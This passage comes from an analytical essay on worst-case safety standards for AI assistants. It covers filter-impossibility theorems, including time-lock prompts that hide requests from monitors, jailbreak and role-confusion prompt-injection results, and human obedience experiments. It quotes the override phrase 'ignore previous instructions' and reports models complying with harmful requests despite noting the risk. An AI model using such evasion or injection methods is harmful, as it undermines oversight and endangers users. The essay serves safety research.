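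The first commenter then reread the paper and withdrew the claim about probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, correctly, since the limit is the bad part's own score. But the critic was also wrong about the theorem, which concerns a kind of behaviour and doesn't require anyone to have seen the model behave that way beforehand. The comparison with passwords is a better objection, because the theorem shows that a bad prompt exists, but its proof finds one by sampling from $P_-$, which attackers can't access. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this, though their fine-tuned copy shows that a rough substitute can be good enough.

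### Zero probabilities, short prompts and monitors

The theorem would not apply if $\alpha$ were exactly zero, but ordinary training does not make it zero. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call alignment training "support-preserving", meaning that it makes harmful outputs less likely but leaves them possible. Developers can set the probability of some words to exactly zero by having the software discard all improbable words at each step. But a prompt that has shifted the weight to the bad part makes harmful words probable, so the software does not discard them.

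Dutt and colleagues also ran several models behind filters that could query the model a limited number of times. As they raised the limit, the rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence that more queries could never bring the rate to zero, because they used keywords to identify harmful outputs. Harmless replies containing those keywords would keep the measured rate above zero even if the filter were perfect.

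A limit on prompt length could help more. In the invented example, a ten-sentence limit would hold the bad part to a weight of about 2% if no sentence can multiply its odds by more than $e$. Some sentences might, as the theorem gives a prompt length that is enough to produce bad behaviour but doesn't rule out shorter ones. General assistants, however, accept whole books. For a prompt of 100,000 words, or 5,000 sentences of 20 words, the bad part would need starting odds below one in $10^{2171}$ to stay under even odds. A length limit is therefore a plausible safeguard for a delivery-address form, but not for an assistant that summarises contracts.

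The theorem also describes only a model on its own. If a separate monitor reads the exchange and can block it, the product no longer behaves according to $P$. Wolf and colleagues analyse a similar but simpler arrangement, in which the model writes $n$ drafts and a scorer picks the best-behaved one. If the bad part's drafts are all bad, the attacker's prompt needs only $(\ln n)/\beta$ more sentences. In the invented example, that is seven more sentences for a thousand drafts. But a monitor that can reject all the drafts does not have this weakness, as long as it recognises the ones it should reject.

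### What filters cannot guarantee

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a monitor can always be built in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. In their setup, someone has a powerful model they do not trust and puts a faster program in front of it to reject dangerous prompts. This filter can be trained by trying out prompts on the model, but has no access to the model's internals. It must accept innocent prompts with high probability, so it cannot simply reject everything. They proved that for some models, no such filter exists, assuming cryptographers can make *time-lock puzzles*.

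A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that takes little work to create and a fixed, large amount of work to open. In the original version, the solver takes a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times in succession, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time:

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

Here $n$ is the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. The only known way for anyone else to solve it is to do the $t$ squarings one after another, and adding computers does not help. Nobody has proved that there is no other shortcut. Quantum computers could break this version, but newer versions based on a different problem may withstand them.

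The proof combines such a puzzle with a model made for the purpose. Writing a prompt involves many arbitrary choices of wording, and an attacker can use those choices to encode a request sealed inside the puzzle while the prompt still reads like any other. The model takes the time to solve the puzzle and then carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve it, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one and has to accept both or reject both.

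No developer would build this model on purpose, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour is contrived. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived before someone exploited them, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through an Ethereum smart contract. That is a reason to treat the result as a warning, but it does not show that the filters on any existing assistant must fail. The assumption about speed is more realistic, because companies want filters that cost little to run, and a filter as capable as the model would itself have to be aligned.

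The team proved a similar theorem for filters that check the model's answers instead of the prompts, although filtering answers seems easier because the filter can see what the model wrote. The theorem holds even for filters with more computing power than the model, but it applies where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a firm away from certain kinds of client. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harmful answers are easy to recognise. A nerve-agent recipe written in plain English is much closer to that easy case.

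The result means that no one can add a low-compute external filter to an arbitrary untrusted model and be sure that the combination is both safe and useful. It doesn't rule out building safety into the model, which the team recommends. This leaves a large gap in step 1 of the objection, since a well-made model might not fail on any input.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves an impossibility result about a different safeguard, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. The computer-checked proof assumes that prompts form a continuous space and that each has a danger score, with prompts below some threshold counting as safe. The wrapper must leave safe prompts unchanged and treat similar prompts similarly. If a series of safe prompts approaches a prompt exactly on the threshold, the wrapper changes none of the prompts in the series. By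 continuity, it cannot change the prompt on the threshold either, so at least one prompt that is not strictly safe gets through.

A prompt that only just reaches the threshold is about the mildest possible failure. Bhatt and colleagues can show that clearly dangerous prompts also get through only by assuming that danger rises steeply near the threshold, faster than the wrapper can reduce it. The continuity assumption is a more serious limitation. The team acknowledges that the theorem does not cover a classifier that passes a prompt scored 0.499 and blocks one scored 0.501, because that is a sudden jump. They also have a version for finite sets of prompts, which does not need continuity. In that version, a wrapper that makes everything safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, but this does little harm if both were requests for nerve agents.

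### Controlling vectors and controlling text

Some of the best evidence for step 1 comes from measuring how much control an input gives over the output. A language model first turns each *token* (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and all later computation uses these vectors. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested what an attacker could do by setting the vectors directly. He chose a random string of tokens as the target, then adjusted the vectors of the first $a$ tokens of the input until the model's most probable continuation was exactly that string. The longest target that he could force in half of his attempts was proportional to $a$:

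$$t_{\max} = \kappa a.$$

$\kappa$ was about 24 in a model with 70 million parameters and about 120 in one with 1.4 billion. One token's worth of vector can thus determine roughly a paragraph of text. This is the scaling law that Turner cited.

Ordinary users type tokens and cannot set vectors, and Fort had far less control when he could change only tokens. In the 70-million-parameter model, he had to replace about eight input tokens to force a single output token. Most of the difference comes from how much information the attacker can choose. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 provides about 16 bits. The vector for that token has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, which is about 500 times as many. The measured difference in control was about 200 times. Fort had predicted a difference like this from the idea that adversarial examples arise when the attacker has many more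 dimensions to work with than the output has. He concluded that turning inputs into tokens is a powerful defence.

How much this supports step 1 depends on what counts as a failure. Someone who forces a model to output an exact string, such as a nerve-agent recipe, must already have that string, so they learn nothing from the output. Forcing an exact string matters more if the system can act, because the string could be a command. It matters more for Turner's purpose too, because any context with a bad output was a problem for the definition. The support is also weaker because Fort's models were small, the text experiment forced at most four tokens, and he was not trying to overcome any training to refuse.

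Images bypass the token barrier because many assistants convert pictures straight into vectors. This helps explain why Carlini, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found in 2023 that image attacks were strong and text attacks were weak. They let two existing text attacks change up to 30 tokens and counted a success when the model produced a given toxic word or phrase. Against GPT-2, an older model with no alignment training, the better attack succeeded in up to 84% of cases. Against Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid such language, neither attack succeeded in more than 8%. The team had found inputs that caused failures but that these attacks missed, and conjectured that better text attacks would eventually give the same control as images.

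Text attacks did improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that safeguards have become more robust and have pushed attackers towards more complicated jailbreaks, which still exist for the company's strongest public models of the time. Across 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to think, lost 7.7%. This weakens the hope that complicated jailbreaks would at least make a model less competent. The empirical side of step 1 has therefore held up well since 2023, even though inputs that cause bad behaviour have become harder to find.

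### Why the word "general" matters

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues doesn't apply to the chatbot that refuses everything, because the chatbot's bad part has zero weight. Bhatt and colleagues mention a similar case, a wrapper that replaces every prompt with one fixed safe prompt. So any argument that *all* systems have failing inputs must be wrong.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, comes close to making such an argument. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable, to conclude that some adversarial prompts will get past any finite set of guardrails. But a single guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample. The statement his proof shows to be unprovable is that every program that outputs a certain harmful prompt $x$ is longer than some number $n$. A filter can block $x$ without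 proving this, because it can block any prompt that might be harmful.

The defensible version of step 1 is that a system that is useful enough cannot also refuse perfectly. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, derive a conflict of this kind from the structure of current language models. They treat a jailbreak as a gradual change to the vectors of a harmful prompt. Under their assumptions, there will generally be directions in which a small change weakens the refusal while the model still interprets the request as harmful. The model's main processing layers would have to cancel out these directions, but the same layers also have to produce good answers to harmless questions, which creates a trade-off. This result depends on the assumptions that the model's computations are smooth and that harmful meaning has a fairly simple representation inside it. And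 as in Fort's experiments, a direction in the space of vectors need not correspond to any words that a person could type.

None of these results shows that every useful system has failing inputs, and some useful systems might have none. For example, a program could respond to each question by displaying the closest article in a carefully vetted encyclopaedia, unchanged. It would accept any input and help a lot of people, and it could not give out a nerve-agent recipe, because the encyclopaedia doesn't contain one. But it couldn't translate a letter, fix a program or answer a question that nobody anticipated, which is what people use general assistants for. Those tasks require a system to produce text that nobody has checked, in response to instructions that nobody has seen before. Step 1 is so far a generalisation from the assistants that people have built. To turn it into a theorem, someone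 would have to prove that no system can produce such text well without sometimes doing so for a request it should refuse.

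## What human susceptibility to manipulation shows

Step 2 of the objection is that humans have failing inputs too, yet we call some humans well-meaning. This needs less evidence than step 1, because one well-meaning person who would do something terrible in some situation is enough to show that having a failing input doesn't rule out being well-meaning. It is harder to show that the people who fail in experiments are well-meaning, and that their failures are similar enough to an AI assistant's for the comparison to be useful.

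### Orders from an authority

The most famous evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), in which 40 volunteers thought they were taking part in a study of learning. An experimenter ordered each of them to punish another man's mistakes with increasingly strong electric shocks, using 30 switches labeled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Twenty-six volunteers continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. The other 14 broke off, but according to *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, everyone was willing to give shocks of 300 volts.

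Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment between August 1961 and May 1962. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, brought the results together. In the baseline version the volunteer could hear the victim cry out from the next room, and 25 of 40 went to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read the plan beforehand had expected about one person in 800 to do so. Small changes to the situation had large effects:

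| Change to the baseline | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person gives the shocks while the volunteer reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| None | 25 of 40 |
| The victim sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The volunteer holds the victim's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves the volunteer to continue alone | 9 of 40 |
| The victim is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
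| Two other "volunteers" (actors) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The volunteer chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

The obedience rate ranged from 2.5% to 92.5%, depending on how Milgram set up the experiment. The groups were small, and Haslam and colleagues note that researchers in Milgram's archive have found troubling discrepancies between his public account and what he did. But Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) found similar behaviour in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, which used a shorter row of ten switches ending at 150 volts. In the version closest to Milgram's, 36 of 40 people pressed all ten.

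Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a test in a real hospital. A stranger calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of the drug Astroten. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow telephone orders for medication. Twenty-one of the nurses set about giving the pills, which were harmless, before an observer stopped them. Only one nurse questioned the caller's identity. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse.

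In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with another overdose order, and only two prepared to carry it out. This time the caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and they were free to consult colleagues. Three things changed at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Having colleagues nearby doesn't always stop people from following a bad order. In a 2020 simulation of emergency care for children, 24 of 48 teams followed an incorrect drug order from an actor playing a senior doctor.

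Hofling's nurses support step 2 better than Milgram's volunteers do. In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 said they hadn't noticed the overdose, and the rest had assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. They were careless or too trusting, but nothing suggests that they wanted to hurt the patient. Milgram's volunteers could hear a man screaming, so they are closer to an assistant that apparently recognises a request as harmful and complies anyway. It is also harder to say that the volunteers meant well.

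### Lures and altered pictures

Attackers can rarely stage a Milgram experiment, but they can send deceptive emails. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of a large Californian health system. Once a month for eight months, the employer sent them a simulated phishing email, a deceptive message with a link that would be dangerous in a real attack. Of the ten different messages used, the least effective was about an Outlook password, and 1.82% of its recipients clicked the link. For a message about vacation policy, 30.8% did.

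In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once. On average, about 12.7% of recipients clicked on each message. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, regardless of what they had done before, about 64% would have clicked at least once. The actual figure is only a little lower, so most of the people who resisted the early messages were not a separate class of careful people. An attacker doesn't need 56% of employees to click to get into the organisation, and about 90 people clicked on even the least effective message.

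Being deceived about a link is a very minor failure, and nobody would call these employees ill-intentioned for it. The study is therefore good evidence that decent people fail under repeated attempts to deceive them, but weak evidence that they would do anything terrible.

People also share some of the failures of image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) describes an experiment in which people saw two pictures, neither of a cat, and chose which looked more like one. The researchers had subtly altered one picture so that classifiers would label it a cat, and the other so that they would label it a truck. Small alterations shifted people's choices by about 2 to 3% towards the picture altered to be labelled a cat. Larger alterations had a stronger effect.

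That effect is tiny compared with what such alterations do to an ordinary classifier, which can go from nearly always right to always wrong. But the comparison is uneven, because attackers can calculate which pixels to change to fool a network, and nobody can yet do that for a brain. The researchers instead tuned their alterations on a set of machine classifiers and measured how much of the effect carried over to people. An attack tuned on people directly might work better. Sohl-Dickstein worries that future AI systems could produce video, sound and text optimised to manipulate one particular viewer, though this experiment is far from showing that they could.

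### What people can do that models may not

The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, start from a drive-through restaurant. A customer orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, yet similar commands have worked on language models. (A *prompt injection* is text that gets a model to follow instructions it should ignore, often by hiding them in a web page or a document that the model reads.)

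Schneier and Raghavan attribute the worker's resistance to several layers of defence. People have instincts about what is normal and what is risky, they remember who has cheated them, and their employers give them procedures for unusual requests. When something feels wrong, people stop to think or ask their boss. Schneier and Raghavan argue that models reduce all these layers of context to similarities between pieces of text. Models also tend to give an answer rather than say "I don't know", and they are trained for the average case, although security depends on handling the outliers.

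The essay's own counterexample is a man who, in the 1990s and 2000s, phoned fast-food restaurants pretending to be a police officer and, over long conversations, persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. The managers complied despite having instincts, training and time to think. The essay offers no measurements for its claim that models fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a third-grader. Its more convincing point is that human defences usually fail slowly, after a con artist has built a false context, while a model may fail on the first message.

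The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) explains the difference more precisely in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. Developers train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. Many jailbreaks create such a conflict, for example by presenting a harmful request as something a student badly needs. People face similar conflicts. If you have promised to meet a friend but pass a serious accident on the way, you have a stronger reason to stop and help than to keep your promise. You can work out what you ought to do *all things considered* by weighing these reasons.

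Psychologists often distinguish quick, intuitive responses from slower deliberation that can notice a conflict and override the first impulse. Millière argues that preference training gives a model only something like the quick responses, so it follows whichever tendency the prompt's wording activates most strongly. People can be manipulated in the same way, but mainly when something like stress, a deadline or too much work stops them from deliberating. The caller in Hofling's experiment created this kind of pressure by saying he was in a desperate hurry.

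Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which looks like deliberation. Millière tested one, DeepSeek R1, and found that it could note a safety concern in its reasoning and still produce a harmful answer. He therefore requires more than the appearance of deliberation. A system has to detect conflicts between norms, judge how much each norm matters in the case at hand, resolve the conflict in a principled way and act on the result. R1 dates from early 2025, and assistants have become considerably harder to jailbreak since then, so its failures don't show what current models lack. Millière acknowledges that training models to reason about safety rules before answering was already reducing both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals at the time.

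Millière finds it hard to imagine a person falling for the jailbreaks he lists, which is plausible, but he cites no experiment that tried them on people. He also says that people can learn to resist manipulation through security training, but Ho and colleagues found very little benefit from the usual kinds. Employees who received training after clicking on a simulated phishing message had an average failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than those who received none, and recent completion of the annual security course made no detectable difference. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but they may have been more careful to begin with. So people have a capacity for deliberation that helps them resist manipulation, but they often don't use it.

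*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for a difference in kind. The software around a model labels each passage of text with its source, such as the user, an outside web page or the model's own reasoning. These labels are supposed to determine how much authority the text has. To test whether they do, the team trained a simple classifier to identify the source from the model's internal activations. They trained it on identical passages under different labels, so it could learn only the effect of the labels.

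They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. When the model's reasoning was correctly labelled, the classifier gave it an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning. The average was 83% when the team removed all the labels, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's words. The model was apparently identifying its own reasoning by how it sounded, and the label made almost no difference.

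This suggested an attack in which outside text imitates the style of the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested it on six OpenAI models from 2025. The models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests when the team asked directly or other testers used standard jailbreaks, but the imitation succeeded about 60% of the time. It worked about as well whether the justification in the text was plausible or absurd. When the team reworded the text to remove the style but kept the argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. The team described the rewording as "nearly invisible to humans" (quoted in Willison 2026).

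The drop to 10% applies only to this attack, which the team designed to exploit confusion about style. But they found a similar pattern in 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data through more ordinary prompt injections. The success rate ranged from 2% when the model showed the least confusion about the source to 70% when it showed the most.

People judge speakers by style as well. Hofling's nurses had only a voice to judge by, and nearly all of them accepted that Dr Smith was a doctor because he talked like one. The models, however, had accurate labels, and their internal representations followed the style anyway. People also don't usually mistake a stranger's letter for their own thoughts. These differences weaken the comparison in step 2. When Milgram moved the victim closer or took the experimenter out of the room, he changed something most people can see as relevant to the decision.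 It is much harder to see why prose style should be relevant to whether to help with a crime.

### Giving both the same attacker

Part of the difference between people and models comes from the conditions in which attackers encounter them. Someone who tries to trick a bank clerk and fails can't easily try again, because the clerk remembers, warns colleagues and may call the police. The clerk could also lose their job if the trick worked. A language model ordinarily starts each conversation with no memory of the last one. An attacker can run many conversations at once, and can practise in private on a model whose weights are public.

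Suppose a clerk and a model are equally gullible, and each falls for one attempt in 10,000. An attacker who gets three tries at the clerk has a 0.03% chance of success. With 10,000 independent tries at the model, the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. We would hear only about the model's failure, even though the two are equally gullible. Once attackers find a prompt that works, they can also use it on every copy of the model, whereas a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next. Developers can remove some of these advantages by banning accounts and monitoring conversations, which makes attacks harder without making the model less gullible.

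An attacker with the same advantages over a person could telephone one nurse, hear her refuse, erase her memory of the call and try again with a different story, thousands of times. No one can run this experiment, but existing ones suggest that the nurse would do badly. Hofling got 21 of 22 nurses to comply using a single script. In the phishing study, the employer tried only ten messages, and changing the message raised the failure rate from under 2% to over 30%. Milgram tried a couple of dozen arrangements by hand over nine months, and obedience rates ranged from 2.5% to 92.5%. An attacker who could reset the victim could search through far more situations and keep only the ones that worked.

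These figures describe groups, though, so they don't show that every individual would do something terrible in some situation. Three of the 40 volunteers held out even in the version where someone else gave the shocks, and perhaps nothing would have moved them. The size of the request also matters. A nurse who would give a double dose on a doctor's orders might still refuse to help a stranger make a nerve agent, however many times the stranger called.

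Attackers can also use some methods on people that they can't use on models, such as threatening their families, offering bribes or keeping them awake for two days. Millière points out that AI systems are not subject to the time pressure and mental overload that usually explain human lapses. So if people and models failed equally often under the same attacker, the model's failures would be harder to excuse.

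The thought experiment probably supports the objection's proponents on one point. A count of known failures makes models look worse than people partly because attackers have been able to search models much more thoroughly. But the thought experiment doesn't account for the findings of Ye and colleagues, whose attack used a single message and no repeated attempts against the model. A person would very likely have resisted a single attempt better than the model did.

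### Does failing under pressure show bad character?

Step 2 also says that we call some of these people well-meaning, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether we are right to. Gilbert Harman, in 1999, and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), argued that experiments like Milgram's undermine the ordinary idea of character. If compassion were a stable trait, the volunteers' behavior should have depended more on who they were and less on whether the experimenter was in the room. Harman doubted that ordinary character traits exist at all. Doris allowed for narrow ones, such as courage when sailing in rough weather, which need not carry over to other situations.

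One reply from their critics was that virtue was always supposed to be rare, so it is no surprise that most volunteers lacked it. Rachana Kamtekar objected that a virtue is a way of reasoning about what to do as a whole, which an experimenter can't infer from one act. Robert Adams argued in 2006 that a real virtue may be frail and depend on favourable circumstances.

The objection to worst-case standards needs something like Adams's view that a good disposition can be real and still give way under enough pressure. If that is right, step 2 is true, and the next question about any failure is how much pressure it took. If Harman is right instead, people who call the 2023 forum author's grandmother good are mistaken, and she isn't an example of a good agent who fails on some inputs. If virtue is real but rare, the volunteers who gave in may not be examples either, and the objection has to assume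 that the few people with real virtue also have breaking points, which Milgram's results don't establish.

The person's state of mind matters too. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* treats inner conflict as a typical part of obedience. Someone who thinks a demand is immoral, feels torn and complies anyway has the right values but fails to act on them. *Shock Treatment* discusses historical research suggesting that Nazi officials knew what they were doing, believed in it and pursued it creatively, rather than blindly following orders as an older view held. An observer who saw only that both kinds of people had carried out an order could not tell them apart.

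A failure is weaker evidence of bad character when more decent people would fail in the same way, as Milgram's results can illustrate. Suppose that one person in a hundred is cruel and would always go to 450 volts, and that everyone else does so at the rates Milgram observed. In the baseline version, 62.5% went to the end, so learning that a particular volunteer did so raises the probability that they are cruel from 1% to only 1.6%. In the version where volunteers chose the shock level themselves, only 2.5% went that far, so the same discovery raises the probability to 29%.

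By the same reasoning, easy jailbreaks matter most when judging assistants. A model that gives out a dangerous recipe only after weeks of deception that would also have fooled a careful chemist resembles the volunteer under orders, but one that does so because someone rephrased the request is closer to the volunteer who freely chose 450 volts. The analogy is imperfect because we have some idea of what is normal for people, but nobody knows how often a well-intentioned AI system would fail in either case.

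### People as an unsafe standard

A 2018 post on an AI safety forum argued that human values probably have adversarial examples, just as image classifiers do. People's sense of right and wrong developed in a limited range of situations, and it may give essentially arbitrary answers outside that range. The post warned that even AI systems aligned with their users could trigger such failures by accident, for example by giving people too much power too quickly, offering them entertainment more addictive than anything that now exists, or coming up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

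Other AI systems could do the same on purpose, and the author thought attackers would have the advantage. A system trained to manipulate someone can easily test whether the person now holds the desired view. A system trained to protect people has no such simple test, because it would have to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest argument.

Several readers accepted that people behave badly on some inputs but doubted how far the parallel went. One pointed out that adversarial examples for image classifiers lie very close to ordinary pictures, while human reasoning has worked well in environments completely unlike those in which it evolved. People can also become suspicious when their intuition and reasoning disagree. The author replied that both can be wrong in the same direction, and gave cults and conspiracy theories as possible examples. Another reader asked how a person's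 values could be mistaken if those values determine right and wrong for that person. The author had no formal answer, but thought people need not treat a random reaction to a bizarre situation as one of their real values.

A wiki page called *Human safety problem* collects similar remarks. One writer says that people count as safe only because they have done well on tests that covered a small part of the situations they could face. Another suspects that much human friendliness is a means of cooperating with people of similar power, and often breaks down when one side becomes much stronger. If so, we can infer little from people's everyday kindness about what they would do with the abilities of an advanced AI system.

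On this reading, human failure is a reason to worry about humans and gives no reassurance about AI. We can live with manipulable people largely because we limit the damage one person's failure can do. Hospitals keep stock lists and have pharmacists check orders, and banks require two signatures for large payments. Anyone who excuses an assistant's failures on some inputs by comparing it with a nurse should also accept similar checks on the assistant. Such checks rely partly on people failing differently. In Milgram's experiment, the presence of two dissenters reduced the number of people who obeyed from 25 in 40 to four. Copies of one model would be poor checks on each other, because a prompt that works on one will probably work on the rest.

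In a 2026 blog post, an AI safety researcher questions whether we should judge machines by human standards. The law treats people and machines differently, and the researcher thinks it should. People are fairly good at judging each other because most of us get nervous when we lie and because we share a long evolutionary history. A person who passes the bar exam probably has many of the other abilities a lawyer needs, but an AI system that passes it may not. Developers also train AI systems to act in ways that people approve of, so a system can seem trustworthy even if it isn't. The post cites adversarial examples as evidence that AI systems rely on "alien concepts", features of the data that people don't use or can't perceive.

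A commenter replied that these failures might come from differences in how people and machines process images rather than from different concepts. Sohl-Dickstein's experiment gives that reply a little support, because if people respond even slightly to alterations tuned on machines, some of the features involved are not entirely alien to us.

The blog post's main point still holds, and it affects step 2. Suppose an ill-meaning agent is twice as likely as a well-meaning one to fall for a certain trick. Having known your grandmother all your life, you might put the odds that she is well-meaning at 1,000 to 1. If she falls for the trick, the odds are still 500 to 1. For a new AI system you might start at even odds, and the same failure would lower them to 1 to 2. We are right to keep trusting people who fail, because we know so much else about them. Until we know as much about an AI system,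 its failures should count for more.

Millière rejects the human standard for a different reason. He argues that just as we want self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, we should want AI systems to resist manipulation better than people do, with a larger margin of safety the more harm they could cause. This is a claim about how safe a product has to be. A car that crashes as often as a human driver may not be safe enough to sell, but we would not conclude from its crash rate that it has the goal of crashing.

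## Whether a standard that nothing meets should be given up

Step 3 of the objection is that a standard nothing can meet doesn't distinguish good systems from bad ones. Much depends on whether "can" means "can now" or "can ever". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while modern bridges fail at a rate below 0.4% per decade. Perhaps no builder in 1875 could have promised the modern rate. That would have been a poor reason to give it up as a goal, and a worse reason to call an unsafe bridge safe.

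AI assistants may be in a similar position, because nobody has proved that a useful general system must have failing inputs. Even if someone proved this, step 3 would only show that the standard is useless for sorting systems into two groups. People also use worst-case standards to decide what to work on, how to design a system and when to trust it with a dangerous job.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

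In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, writes that researchers assume the worst for several reasons and often confuse them. A proof that no system meets a worst-case standard would undermine some of these reasons but not others.

One reason to keep a worst-case standard is that something may be optimising against you. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the same contrast as the earlier example of the ten-word ending. Random inputs would practically never trigger a very rare failure, but an intelligent adversary who understands the program might still find it.

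Shlegeris argues that in such cases it is not reassuring that bad inputs or actions are a tiny share of the total. To dismiss a failure as far-fetched, you have to show that nobody is selecting for it, that it doesn't exist, or that an adversary couldn't find it. If every system has failing inputs, you can no longer show that they don't exist, but the adversary is no weaker. So this reason for a worst-case standard still applies wherever the adversary is strong enough to find the remaining failures, and in those cases it is bad news that no system meets the standard.

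People also expect the worst when most of the possible outcomes are bad. Training produces one of a vast number of possible models, and some researchers think most of those are misaligned. But training isn't a search for a misaligned one. If half of the models it might find were aligned, we would have even odds of getting an aligned one, whereas an enemy who could choose would pick a misaligned one every time. Shlegeris admits he has confused these two situations. The argument about training depends on how common misaligned models are, so finding that every model fails on some input barely affects it.

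Cryptographers assume the worst partly for convenience. They design as if an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Alignment researchers who borrow this approach can answer a charge of pessimism by saying that nobody has yet convinced them that their assumptions make the problem impossible. A proof of step 1 would rule out that answer and force them to relax the assumptions. Irving relaxed them in his reply to Turner by asking for a definition that also restricted the inputs.

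Another reason concerns where work makes the most difference. Suppose the chance of success, $p$, follows a logistic curve (an S-shaped one) as research progresses. Then a small amount of progress raises $p$ in proportion to

$$p(1-p),$$

which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. Researchers who expect things to go well should therefore work on scenarios somewhat worse than they expect. But the same formula gives zero for a hopeless scenario. If no system could withstand an all-powerful attacker, this reason would favour preparing for a weaker one.

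The other reasons on the list don't require any system to be perfect. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data, but thinks there are probably a hundred equally plausible ways for things to go wrong. If each had an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. Preventing half of them would reduce that to 39%, which is well worth doing even if nobody can prevent them all. People also tend to be too optimistic about their plans, and assuming the worst is a crude way to correct for that.

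### When one failure is too many

In 2022 Redwood Research distinguished low-stakes settings, where no single decision can cause a catastrophe, from high-stakes settings, where one can. An assistant that writes product descriptions works in a low-stakes setting. It will make mistakes, but people can correct them and retrain it, so good average behaviour is enough. The main difficulty in such settings is telling good outputs from bad ones. In a high-stakes setting, retraining the system after a catastrophe is too late, so even a very low average failure rate may be too high.

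In the Redwood paper *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix, Shlegeris and colleagues aimed for a system that does its ordinary job well without even one catastrophic failure in deployment. This is weaker than the worst-case standard, because a failing input that never comes up in deployment does no harm. But nobody can list in advance the inputs that will come up, so the team let its attackers use any text they liked.

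The team used injury in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The team trained the classifier on fan fiction passages that people had labelled, then improved it in three rounds of adversarial training. In the first, contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier accepted. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the team added the new examples to the training data and trained a new classifier.

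The team could set the classifiers to be very cautious. The classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but the generator could write another continuation, and human judges liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. In a test of 100,033 random passages, 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two. At that rate, a hundred million passages would include about 2,000 missed injuries.

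Deliberate attacks were far more efficient than random sampling. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would cost about $10,000 in labelling, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The failures they found also became less blatant. One of the worst for the original classifier was a passage in which a character had lost a hand, while one of the worst for the final classifier only implied that somebody's father had died.

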